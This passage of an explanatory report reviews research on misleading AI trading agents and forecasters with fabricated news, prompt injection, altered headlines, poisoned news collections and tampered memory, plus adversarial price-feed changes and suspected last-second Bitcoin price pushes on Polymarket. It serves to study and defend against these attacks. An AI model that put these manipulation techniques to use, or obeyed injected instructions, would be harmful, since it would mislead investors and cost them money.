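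Prices recovered quickly partly because somebody with authority could deny each story at once. Emulex knew it had issued no press release, and the White House knew there had been no explosion. Commodity traders often have no such source. If somebody published a false report of a poor harvest in a distant region, nobody could disprove it with a phone call, and it might affect prices for much longer than a few minutes.

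## How easily does fabricated text change what AI trading agents do?

In simulations, a few sentences of false news often change what an AI trading agent buys or sells. The share of decisions that changed ranges from under 1% to 100%, depending on the model, how the agent is built, how much access the attacker has and what the researchers counted as success. The researchers did not try any of the attacks on a live market.

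### From a headline to an order

A trading agent built on a large language model reads the news alongside market data and makes a trading decision. In the agent that Wang and Saxena tested, a short program sends OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a single request containing a stock's price, standard indicators of its recent trend, the account's cash and current position, and the latest news. The model returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and two prices at which to close the position automatically, one to lock in a profit and one to limit a loss.

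Other agents take several steps. One agent in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) considers a stock that has just fallen after bad news. The model receives the day's price move, the recent trend and the headlines published since the last five closes. In one step, it judges whether the news will affect the company's profits for several years. It then buys, sells short or passes, and any position closes after 20 trading days. Larger designs imitate a trading firm, with a separate model call for each analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager.

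Ordinary investors could use AI trading agents by 2026. That year the American broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Interactive Brokers described its version as "controlled by the client", which suggests that a person still has the final say. It's unclear how many people let an agent trade unattended, and anyone with a profitable agent has a reason to keep quiet.

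Some agents trade with real money. Ren and colleagues describe a public contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives, and most lost money. They also report that the American guidance on managing the risks of financial models, which regulators replaced in April 2026, does not cover AI agents.

### Following the rules while being misled

A prompt injection tells the agent to do something its owner did not ask for, such as ignoring its trading rules. The agent can refuse because the new instruction conflicts with the old ones. A false report contains no instruction. If the owner has told the agent to sell on serious bad news, the agent is following that instruction when it sells after reading a false report of such news.

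The agent in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* is told to treat headlines as data, not instructions. This is a sensible guard against prompt injection, but it doesn't protect against false headlines, since the agent is supposed to use headlines as data. In another part of the study, the model has to note whether the headlines report a new fact or only repeat old news, and an invented event would count as a new fact.

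Wang and Saxena's earlier review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), covered 15 academic trading agents. None of them both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' coverage.

The closest thing to a real case involved instructions rather than false news. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2025 incident in which someone allegedly used the dashboard of a trading agent called AIXBT to send it fraudulent prompts. The agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. If the report is right, the attacker stole the ether through the dashboard and did not need to mislead a market.

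### The largest experiment

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena published results from about 10,000 simulated decisions by an AI trading agent on 15 American stocks. They recorded what the agent did when given the ordinary news for each stock, then added one piece of hostile text and asked again, ten times for each combination of text and stock. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

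Fabricated information succeeded in 62% of trials and prompt injection in 14%. Random variation can't explain these results, because the agent repeated its original decision in all 150 reruns without any added text. A quarter of the prompt injection attempts targeted tools that this agent did not have, and excluding them raises the success rate to 16%.

The false reports succeeded because they looked credible. In one test, Wang and Saxena removed the wording that made a report look trustworthy but kept its claim, and the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The agent had no way to look anything up, so it judged the report by its style. Genuine breaking news has the same style, so a filter that blocked that style would also block the news the agent is there to trade on.

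When a false report written for one company appeared in the news for another, it changed only 7% of the agent's decisions. So the agent usually detected the mismatch, even though it could not determine whether the claim was true.

The attacks' success rate varied more by stock, from 34% to 87%, than by type of false information. Much of the variation between stocks seems to come from what the agent would have done without the attack. For example, when the agent already owned the stock, none of the attacks counted as successful, but only because it was about to sell anyway.

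A manipulator would need to know which way the agent will trade. In a separate set of 990 trials with reports of invented events, the decision changed in 543, and 474 of those changes were in the direction the text was meant to cause. The intended trade therefore occurred in about 48% of trials, a more useful number for judging the threat than the 62%.

### Would a better model or a more cautious agent help?

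Wang and Saxena compared two models on five attacks and five stocks. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 44% of the time against the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o ignored invented price indicators, which contradicted the real ones it had been given. But it still acted on false reports of specific events 93% of the time, since none of its other inputs contradicted them.

GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before answering, changed its decision in 45% of cases. It ignored false reports of events only when it had no plan to trade the stock. Wang and Saxena could not turn down GPT-5's randomness as they had with the smaller models, so they treated the majority of three runs as its normal decision. Some of the 45% may therefore be ordinary variation. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models might behave differently.

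In all the tests so far, the false item came at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial. A real manipulator would not label it. Wang and Saxena therefore placed each of the 12 strongest false reports at the top of the news as an ordinary headline, using three stocks and four models.

| Model | Changed decisions, fake labelled | Changed decisions, fake unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
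| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune to the false reports when they were labelled. Without the label, it still had the lowest rate of any model, at 46%. The unlabelled report had also moved from the end of the news to the beginning, so the label may not account for the whole difference. These reports were the ones that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so an average false report would probably be less effective.

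The owner's settings mattered about as much as the model. In a smaller test, an agent with aggressive instructions changed its decision 70% of the time, compared with 28% for one with conservative instructions. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not help, but those headlines were general market commentary. Wang and Saxena did not test real reports that contradicted the false one, which an agent would often see within minutes of a hoax.

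### Teams of agents

Wang and Saxena also tried three ways of splitting the decision between several agents, and compared them with a single agent on eight stocks.

In the hierarchical version, three analysts look at the company's finances, its price and the mood of the market. An aggregator combines their views, and a trader acts on the result. The attack succeeded 9% of the time against this version, compared with 75% against a single agent. In a second version, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader, and the attack succeeded 28% of the time. In the third, three analysts debate for two rounds before the trader decides, and the attack succeeded 74% of the time. Wang and Saxena think the debate made one false report look like agreement among three analysts.

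The false story appeared in some agent's output in every run, including the hierarchical team's runs, so that team did not detect the fake. Its aggregator passed on a hedged summary, and the trader declined to act on it.

If true and false breaking news look alike to a model, a team that ignores nine out of ten false reports may also ignore many true ones. The experiment does not measure this. Its test for false alarms used ordinary news, on which the agents rarely trade, and the hierarchical team normally traded only one of the eight stocks.

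Na and colleagues' results also suggest that the 9% may not hold for other agents. They simulated trading in Bitcoin and four large technology stocks over the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training data ended, and counted an attack as successful only if the decision changed to the one the attacker wanted. In one design, three analysts report to a single decision-maker, much like Wang and Saxena's hierarchy. Against the GPT-4.1 version, replacing a tenth of the news articles with false ones succeeded on 6% of possible days when the attacker wanted it to sell and 24% when the attacker wanted it to buy. With Qwen3, an open model from China, the rates were 17% for selling and 67% for buying.

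Majority voting gave only partial protection against false news. With GPT-4.1, misleading one of three voting analysts made the team sell on only 0.7% of possible days but buy on 44%. The misled analyst needed one other vote for a majority. The analysts leaned towards buying, and on 45% of the days at least one of the two untouched analysts was already in favour. When the attack reached two of the three analysts, its success rate rose to 69%.

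Still, every team in Na and colleagues' study was harder to mislead than a single agent with the same model. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker planted harmless-looking social media posts in the material that an analyst reads. This made a single agent's results much worse, but a hierarchical team, in which two coordinators compared the findings of analysts using different sources, earned nearly the same return as without the attack. Extra agents seem to help when they have different information and a coordinator compares it. If they all read the same false report, adding agents may only make it look better supported.

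### Other ways in

The idea of misleading trading models with small changes to text is older than these agents. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes experiments in which quoting someone else's tweet with a word or two changed fooled models that predict share prices.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) alters real headlines in ways a reader would not see, using look-alike letters or text that only software reads. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that writes misleading versions of financial news and learns from the targeted agent's reactions. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tampers with parts of the agent itself, including its record of what it owns. The studies give the attacker different access and define success differently, so their main results are hard to compare.

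| Study | What the attacker can do | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Post in public | Any change in action or quantity | 62% of trials |
| Na and colleagues | Replace a tenth of the news articles | A change to the action the attacker wants | 19–22% of possible days |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Add fake news daily, see the agent's results and alter its instructions | Any change in action | 26.7% of days |
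| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one stock's headlines on one day | A lower return after 14 months | 3.67 points lower on average |
| Sua and colleagues | Plant posts in an analyst's reading | A shift in beliefs and returns | Large for one agent, small for a team |
| *TradeTrap* | Change components inside the system | Different decisions and final value | Small faults grew into large losses |

The attacker in Wang and Saxena's study has the least access but the highest success rate, partly because the study defines success more loosely and partly because the victim is a single small model. Na and colleagues succeeded 19–22% of the time against a full team of agents acting as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, but 70% of the time when they used a mixture of methods against a single agent based on GPT-4.1.

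The two studies' results differ on prompt injection. In Na and colleagues' tests, instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded on 24–30% of possible days, at least as often as false news, and the difference was not statistically significant. The large gap Wang and Saxena found between the two methods may therefore be specific to their agent, whose instructions set out a strict trading policy.

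#### Altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues' trading system combined a price forecast with a score for how positive the day's headlines were, and managed $1 million across ten large American companies. Without any attack, it returned 19.2% over 14 months, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day, and repeated the simulation for every company and day that had news. With the look-alike letters, the system failed to recognize the company's name in 99% of headlines, so it ignored those headlines. This lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. Hidden text lowered it by 3.18 points on average. The abstract calls these annual returns, but they cover the full 14 months of the simulations.

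The most harmful attack, on one company's headlines on 28 February 2024, lowered the return over 14 months by 17.70 points. Attacking another company a day later would have raised it by 4.58 points. Nobody could have known in advance which way the return would move, so the average is a better guide than the worst case. It's also surprising that one day's headlines could have such a large effect. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed decision altered how the system divided its money from then on. A harmless change might also have made such a sensitive system do much better or worse, and some of the measured loss may reflect that.

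Even after an average attack, the system earned about twice as much as the version that ignored the news. The attack also works only if someone alters headlines at the publisher or on the way to the trading firm, and the firm doesn't clean the text before the model reads it.

#### An attacker that learns

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their program on 60 days of Bitcoin trading in spring 2023. It changed the agent's decision on 16 of those days, or 26.7%. The study's other main figure, 69%, is the share of the items the agent retrieved that were fake. So the agent was reading mostly false news and still made the same decision on 44 of the 60 days. Ren and colleagues describe the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision, which doesn't match the paper's definition.

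The attacker also had unusual access, since it could see the agent's returns and decisions and add text to its instructions. The attack still changed 14 decisions when it couldn't alter the instructions, and 13 without the feedback on returns and decisions. Most of the effect therefore came from the fake news.

The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three simpler attacks changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%, so returns are a poor measure of how harmful an attack was. As a defence, the researchers gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past, which reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11. The difference is only five days, but the idea is sensible because it lets the agent compare a story with prices.

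#### Tampering from inside

Ren and colleagues report in *TradeTrap* that small changes spread until the agent had put far too much money into a few positions, without setting off its risk controls. False entries in the agent's memory also persisted across sessions. An intruder who can change the agent's own records might well be able to place orders directly, so these results are more relevant to faults and insiders than to false news.

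Na and colleagues found something similar when they attacked the risk manager, the last agent in their team. The attack succeeded on 96–99% of possible days because no other agent checked the risk manager's decision. False news succeeded on only 31% of days, even when it made up 80% of the feed.

### Programs that forecast events from the news

Prediction-market traders can use a related kind of program, which searches news articles and estimates the probability of an event. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested whether machine-written articles could shift these estimates. They used 500 questions with known answers, two thirds of them from Polymarket, and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. The attacker could publish articles but knew nothing about the forecasting program.

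Among forecasts that started on the side of 50% the attacker didn't want, one false article moved 56% to the other side, and five moved 69–73%. These figures overstate the effect of the false content, because forecasts changed sides 12% of the time when the researchers simply reran the program, and balanced articles on the same topic moved 17–32%. After subtracting the effect of balanced articles, five false articles shifted the estimated probability by about 13 to 23 percentage points.

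Wang and Saxena did not run an equivalent test with neutral text, and they acknowledge that adding any block of text might account for part of their 62%. The same claim failed without its signs of credibility, which suggests this effect was small, at least for that claim.

Lu and Zhang's forecasters were also poor before the attack, and a trader who relied on them would have lost money even without manipulation. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. The best forecaster scored 0.184 before the attack and 0.372 after it. Only 15% of the events happened, and answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127. Market prices scored 0.074.

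Reading news made the models overestimate how likely events were, so false articles arguing that an event would not happen made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Lu and Zhang used small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they accept that larger ones may be more sceptical. They also added the articles directly to the collection, whereas a real manipulator would have to wait for a news service to pick them up.

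The same articles had the same effect on the forecasters whether their label named a major news agency or an obscure site. This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's finding that signs of credibility were decisive. One proposed explanation is that trading agents respond to sources in a way that forecasters do not. A simpler possibility is that the two studies changed different things. Wang and Saxena changed the wording of the report, while Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to each article, which their program may have dropped when it condensed the article into bullet points before making a forecast.

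Lu and Zhang tried three defences. Accepting articles only from well-known publishers blocked unknown sites but not articles that falsely claimed to come from an accepted publisher. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median roughly halved the effect of five false articles and also improved accuracy when there was no attack. This method works as long as most of the articles are genuine. A filter for machine-written text removed every false article at first but missed most of them once the writing became less predictable.

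A stricter relevance cut-off made things worse because it mostly removed real articles. The false articles were written for the question, so they scored higher for relevance than real news.

### From a changed decision to a profit

These experiments mainly test the second condition for profitable manipulation, that the output changes by enough to matter. The researchers usually put the text into the agent's feed themselves, so they assume the first condition, that the system accepts the text. That assumption is more plausible here than for satellite data, because a public post costs almost nothing and some agents read social media.

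The evidence is weakest for the third condition, that the market price follows. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of historical prices, which the agent's trades could not change. Each false report led the agent to trade about $16,000 of stock, most of the $20,000 it could spend. They estimate that an order of this size in a thinly traded stock would slip by $5–20 from the expected price. Someone who knew the order was coming could capture some of that, but would need many misled agents to make it worthwhile.

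The effect on the victims was inconsistent. A single false report changed the agent's final balance very little. A long campaign of good news left it $1,309 better off on average, on $10,000 of its own money, because prices happened to rise and one stock rose a lot. A campaign of bad news cost it $309. In Na and colleagues' study, one attempt with false news raised the value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of $4. Sustained false news did more damage there, wiping out nearly all of the voting team's 12-point lead over simply holding the assets. The team with a single decision-maker kept part of a smaller lead.

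A victim's loss is not the same as the manipulator's profit. Ren and colleagues mention one simulation that did measure that profit. In it, a trading program that could also post on an artificial social network learned to mislead another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%. The whole market was simulated, with far fewer traders to correct a wrong price than a real market has.

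No study compared the agents with people. Wang and Saxena's agent saw one feed and could not search the web, call the company or wait for a denial. A human trader with the same restrictions might have sold too, and many people sold during the Emulex hoax. But an agent can now act before its owner has seen the story. Checking takes time, and Wang and Saxena argue that news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes, which discourages owners from adding checks.

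### Would many agents move together?

Wang and Saxena's larger worry is that thousands of agents will read the same feeds, use the same few models and follow similar instructions. A manipulator would then need only one false post to reach them all. Human traders disagree about news, so a seller usually finds a buyer. But if a false report led most agents to sell within a few seconds, there might not be enough buyers, and the sales could set off other programs that follow prices.

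Some evidence suggests that AI trading agents may react alike to the same fabricated text. Wang and Saxena's main agent gave the same answer in all 150 reruns, so copies of it would behave alike if they held the same positions. Four models from three companies also reacted to the same false reports. Ren and colleagues cite a simulated market in which agents with similar instructions traded in similar ways, and a study in which models copied whatever analyst rating appeared in the text, even if it was fake.

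There is also evidence that fabricated text would not move all agents in the same way. In experiments at the Federal Reserve, agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied more on their own information. Another study found that different models had distinct and stable trading styles. Larger models often give different answers to an identical question, and in one set of financial tasks, leading models repeated their answer between 50% and 96% of the time. Wang and Saxena themselves found that whether a report worked depended heavily on the agent's instructions and existing holdings, which differ among real investors.

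The number of agents also matters. The 2.3 million Emulex shares sold during the 2000 collapse went for very roughly $170 million. Selling that much at $16,000 each would take about 10,000 agents, all of which would have to own the shares or be willing to sell them short. Fewer might be enough if their selling frightened other traders or came when few people were trading. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part in the 2013 fall, and they leave open how many agents it would take to move a price.

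The argument is plausible but untested. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading in a live market. A single firm's records could not settle the question, because herding is visible only across many firms' accounts. Brokers that let customers connect agents could look for it in their order records after the next well-known hoax, if they can tell which orders came from agents.

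## Can traders distort the prices that models and contracts rely on?

Trading programs use prices and orders as well as news, and traders can change prices and orders without forging anything. Buying tends to raise a price, selling tends to lower it, and anyone with an account can place orders. Some of the market data that a forecasting model uses therefore comes from people who may want its forecasts to be wrong.

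In laboratory tests, small changes to price or order data have misled models, though no simulated attacker made money this way. The best evidence from a real market involves a contract rather than a model. In 2026, traders appear to have pushed the price of Bitcoin in the last seconds before bets on it paid out.

### Altering a price feed

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) attacked models that predict whether a share price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. They trained three neural networks of different designs on late-2017 prices of companies in the S&P 500. For each prediction, a model received 25 minutes of price records, condensed into 17 numbers such as recent returns and trends. On later data, the models got the direction right 66–68% of the time.

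The attacker in this study controls the feed and does not trade. The attacker could be a hacker who intercepts the data between a broker and a trading program, a dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into a broker's systems. Prices change too fast for an attacker to calculate a new alteration each time, so the researchers looked for one fixed pattern of small changes that would work on data they hadn't seen. They calculated it from three days of prices in January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks. The pattern changed prices by about 0.02%, or 3 to 4 cents on a $141 share.

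Adding the pattern flipped 40–44% of the models' predictions, while random changes of the same size flipped 16–18%. The models then predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, but this makes the attack look stronger than it was. Half of the test samples were real rises, so an undisturbed model would probably have predicted a rise about half the time.

A pattern calculated from any one of the networks made the other two predict a rise 93–95% of the time, so an attacker might not need access to the target model's internals. But the three models shared training data and some code, and Nehemya and colleagues think the shared code explains the result. A trading firm's private model would probably have much less in common with an attacker's substitute model.

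In the same study, retraining a model on altered data reduced the share of predicted rises under attack to about 70%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered data from almost 70% to just under 60%. A trader would have to accept the lower accuracy every day for protection against a rare event.

They did not simulate any trades. A misled program would still buy at the market price, so to profit, the attacker would need to already own the shares and mislead enough programs to raise the price.

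### Placing misleading orders

Someone without access to a broker's feed can still change the order book, the public list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. Nehemya and colleagues describe a 2020 study that misled a trading program this way, but say the method suits only thinly traded shares. In a busy market, the book can change completely before the attacker finishes placing orders.

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) simulated a market with 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The market maker raised its prices when the order book held more buy orders than sell orders, and lowered them when it held more sell orders. An attacking program that did not know this rule trained an imitation model to predict the next price move from the public order book, and used it to choose small orders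 that might mislead the market maker.

In Miot's simulation, an attacker's orders cut the market maker's median profit to 92% of its normal level over a million rounds of trading. Random orders of the same size cut it to 95%, so the careful choice of orders accounted for only three of the eight points. The attacker lost about 50,000 units of simulated money on average, nearly as much as the market maker's normal median profit of 54,000. Ordinary investors benefited instead. Miot accepts that a profitable version of the attack would need more work.

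In this simulation, the attacker, the investors and the market maker all cancelled their unfilled orders every round. The attacker's behaviour resembles order spoofing, a practice that has led to prosecutions, but cancelled orders alone would not have distinguished the attacker from the others.

Both studies used small models and either simulated or historical prices. The 2025 and 2026 research adds evidence from real trading records. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports that Columbia University researchers found that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, made up an average of 25% of all trading on Polymarket over three years. A program that treats heavy trading as a sign of new information would misread this activity, and an investigator might too. The doubled volume on the Paris temperature contracts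 was already weak evidence of a plot, and it is even weaker if a quarter of the site's trading is artificial.

### Pushing the price that settles a contract

Many futures settle in cash, meaning that holders receive or pay an amount that depends on the market price when the contract ends, and no oil or cattle is delivered. In 1992, the economists Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi showed how a trader can exploit this by building up a position in the contract and then trading the underlying asset just before settlement to move its price.

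Suppose a trader's contracts gain $10,000 for every $1 rise in the price of oil. If it costs $4,000 to lift the price by $1 for a moment, the trader makes $6,000. The scheme is profitable only if the contracts gain more than it costs to move the price. The trader doesn't need to know anything about oil, and other holders of the contract bear the loss. In a related case at the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022, a trader drove up a token's price and borrowed against its inflated value.

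If a contract pays $1 or nothing, a tiny push to the underlying price can change the payout, but, as with the temperature bets, only when that price is already close to the payout threshold.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The suspected case mentioned earlier involves Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which open every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, two price readings decided each contract's result, one at the start of the five minutes and one at the end. Both came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

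In half of all five-minute windows, Bitcoin's price moved by less than 0.07%, so a very small push to the price could often change which side won. The potential winnings were modest, with about 105,000 contracts traded on Polymarket in the median window, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But a manipulator had to outweigh only the last few seconds of trading on Binance.

The timing of the bursts is stronger evidence of manipulation than the overall 50% rise in late order flow. Dai and colleagues looked at the roughly 6% of windows in which the contract traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, when a small push could still decide the outcome. Late order flow, measured relative to trading earlier in the window, was typically 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others. About a quarter of the late price move reversed in the ten seconds after settlement,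 compared with a tenth in the other windows. Real news would have moved the price permanently, and there was no such reversal before the contract launched.

They then divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window by the typical flow earlier in that window, and flagged the 10% of windows with the highest ratio. In those 1,613 windows, late flow averaged $1.7 million, against $68,000 in the others. The flagged windows fell more often at night and on weekends, when the same amount of money moves the price further. When traders had put the favourite's chance at 90% or more and the late burst went against it, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for equally strong favourites in ordinary windows.

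That comparison can't prove manipulation by itself. Any large burst of buying moves the price, whether the buyer is trying to move it or reacting to news, and the researchers picked these windows because they had large bursts. Dai and colleagues make the same point about one of their later tests. It is harder to explain innocently why the bursts grew most where they could decide a payout and why the price then reversed.

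### Who gained

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each wallet's profit without knowing who owned it. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified.

| Group | Number of wallets | Result in flagged windows | Result in other windows |
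|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million gain | $0.1 million gain |
| Market makers | 227 | $0.6 million loss | $3.1 million gain |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | $7.6 million loss | $3.2 million loss |

These results cover 56 days in early 2026. The labelled group's gain ranges from $4.1 million to $10 million depending on how strict the thresholds are, and retail traders pay for most of it in every case.

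The label is based on profits, not observed intent. The Binance data do not identify traders, so the study could not connect any of these wallets to the late Bitcoin purchases. Some owners may have been lucky, or noticed the pattern and bet accordingly.

Any rule that selects wallets by profit will find a group that made money, even if none of them manipulated prices. After Polymarket changed its settlement rule and the pushes seemed to stop, Dai and colleagues applied the same profit threshold to the windows with the largest flows over the whole final minute. It still selected 184 wallets, which had made $1.1 million in those windows. Luck and ordinary skill therefore probably explain some of the $8.2 million, but not most of it.

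The $8.2 million also excludes Polymarket's fees and the cost of the Bitcoin trades. It averages about $5,100 per flagged window, or 0.3% of the $1.7 million average burst. If the labelled wallets' owners moved the price, they made a profit as a group only if buying and reselling the Bitcoin cost less than 0.3% of the burst. This seems achievable for a trader who pays low fees, since the price usually moves by less than 0.07% in a whole window.

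### Could it have been hedging?

Market makers could have caused the bursts without meaning to manipulate anything. A market maker that has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. If several did this just before the contracts ended, their purchases would lift Bitcoin's price.

Dai and colleagues reply that the bursts often came when there was almost nothing to hedge. Once a contract is 90% certain, its value hardly responds to Bitcoin's price, yet late bursts overturned a third of these outcomes. This argument is weakened because a sudden price move can reopen a nearly settled contract and give market makers something to hedge. The researchers answer that such hedging could only follow the initial price move.

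The evidence on timing and size is more convincing. In windows with an upward push, the market makers' exposure grew steadily, but net purchases of Bitcoin on Binance were close to zero for the first three and a half minutes. About $1.7 million of net buying then came in the last ten seconds. By then the market makers were short roughly 1,350 contracts and could lose at most about $1,400, so hedging doesn't explain purchases of that size.

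The 821 wallets together held about 8,800 "up" contracts by the end of such a window. If their owners had wanted to hedge, they would have sold Bitcoin, which would have pushed the price down rather than up.

### What averaging the price changed

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and news outlets had covered it by mid-July. On 7 August Polymarket stopped settling the contract on single readings, and from 14 August it settled on the average price over the last 60 seconds.

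If a trader lifts Bitcoin's price by 0.06% for only the last ten seconds of a minute, a single reading at the end rises by the full 0.06%, but the 60-second average rises by only 0.01% (0.06% × 10/60). To raise the average by 0.06%, the trader would have to push the price six times as far or hold it up for the whole minute while other traders sold into it.

The researchers compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. The table shows how often the less likely side won in ordinary windows and in flagged windows where the late burst backed that side.

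| Favourite's estimated chance | Before: ordinary windows | Before: burst backs the underdog | After: ordinary windows | After: burst backs the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40% | 66% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 32% | 59% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 19% | 49% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 10% | 49% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Before the switch, a burst made an underdog far more likely to win. After it, bursts didn't help, and in the top two rows, underdogs did worse than usual, possibly by chance. The extra late trading in undecided windows and the price reversal also disappeared.

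Profits fell just as sharply. Dai and colleagues applied their flagging rule to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in flagged windows. In the 79 days afterwards, the same wallets made $8,000 in flagged windows, and only 323 of them were still trading. Some of that fall was bound to happen, because the researchers chose these wallets for having done well, and traders who did well partly by luck tend to do worse afterwards. The publicity may also have deterred some traders. The order-flow and price evidence is a better reason to credit the new rule, because it does not depend on choosing winners.

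There is little sign that traders adapted by pushing the price for the whole minute. Some order flow moved earlier in the minute, but it did not concentrate in the undecided windows. In the windows with the largest flows over the full minute, about $5,700 changed hands between winners and losers, compared with $5,600 in the rest.

### Do longer contracts solve the problem?

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled in the same way as the five-minute contract but showed much less of the pattern. Late order flow rose by about 7% at settlement, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and the price did not reverse. Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price over fifteen minutes than over five, so a small push at the end changes the winner less often.

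This comparison covers October 2025 to February 2026, before the five-minute contract existed, and traders may not yet have learned the technique. An appendix to the same study supports this possibility with data from after the five-minute contract launched. At moments when both contracts settled together but only the fifteen-minute one was still undecided, late order flow was about three times as large as when neither was undecided, and the price reversal was deeper. There were only about 130 such moments, so the estimate is rough. It suggests that longer contracts give manipulators fewer chances but do not stop them from using the ones they get.

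Contract length matters beyond cryptocurrency. In August 2026 Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver, and CME Group offers hourly event contracts on futures. CME's contracts settle on the average price over the final 30 or 60 seconds, weighted by trade size. Nasdaq's fixed-payout options on the Nasdaq-100 share index settle on the price from the exchange's closing auction, which pools many traders' orders. Dai and colleagues did not test any of these contracts for manipulation. Averaging and auctions should both make a last-second attempt to move the price less effective, though a trader with enough money can still move an average in a thin market.

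### Does manipulation make prices less accurate?

Earlier research on prediction markets suggested that manipulation does little lasting damage to prices. In a 2009 theoretical paper, the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because informed traders can profit from the manipulator's bad trades, which gives more people a reason to become well informed. In laboratory markets they ran with David Porter, other traders expected biased orders and discounted them. In a 2008 study of political betting markets, Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf used a field experiment and a century of records and found that the effects of known manipulation attempts soon faded.

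The Bitcoin pushes faded too, with the price beginning to reverse within ten seconds, but the contract had already paid out. In an election market, a manipulator can move the price of a contract but not the number of votes, so someone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it and collect when the votes come in. Pushing Bitcoin's price changes the result of the bet, so a trader who correctly judged that the push would not last still loses. The forecasters who were right about the weather in Paris had the same problem.

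Time makes a difference as well. Traders in a political market may have weeks to correct a bad price. Here they had seconds.

Dai and colleagues also built a model in which manipulation harms people who never trade with the manipulator. In a window with two orders, an early sale takes Bitcoin's price below the line. Normally a late purchase would bring it back, because sellers would suspect that the buyer knew something and raise their price. If the purchase might be an attempt to manipulate the price, sellers raise their price less, and Bitcoin ends up slightly below the line.

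In one worked example, an ordinary buyer's chance of being paid is 0.386 + 0.228 × h, where h is the chance that an "up" contract pays after an early sale and a late purchase. Without a manipulator, h is one half and the contract is worth the 50 cents it costs. With a manipulator, h falls to about 0.37 and the contract is worth 47 cents. By the model's formulas, this happens even if the manipulator buys or sells the contract first only about 4% of the time. Part of the buyer's 3-cent loss goes to the market maker, who gains from the mispricing without charging a spread.

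The model also predicts that Bitcoin's closing price becomes less informative, but this result comes partly from assuming that only the manipulator can trade in the last moment, which shuts out better-informed traders. In reality, many people trade in the last ten seconds. The evidence that bettors lost money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Bitcoin's price became a worse guide to its value for more than a few seconds.

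Those few seconds could still matter to a model that records prices at the end of each five-minute period, as many simple models might. Before the switch, Bitcoin's price typically moved by about 0.02% in the last ten seconds of a window, roughly the size of the changes that misled the share-price models. But the attack on those models needed a particular pattern across 25 minutes of data, and random changes of the same size flipped fewer than one prediction in five. Nobody has shown that pushing Bitcoin's price in this way misled a forecasting model.

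## Is falsifying a forecast's data illegal?

Almost every scheme described so far would break some law in the United States, the European Union or Britain. But there is no general offence of falsifying the data behind a forecast, so prosecutors have to choose among laws on market manipulation, fraud, computers and government property. Some of these laws apply only if a price moved, some only to certain kinds of contract, and nearly all the criminal ones depend on what the accused knew or intended.

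### American offences

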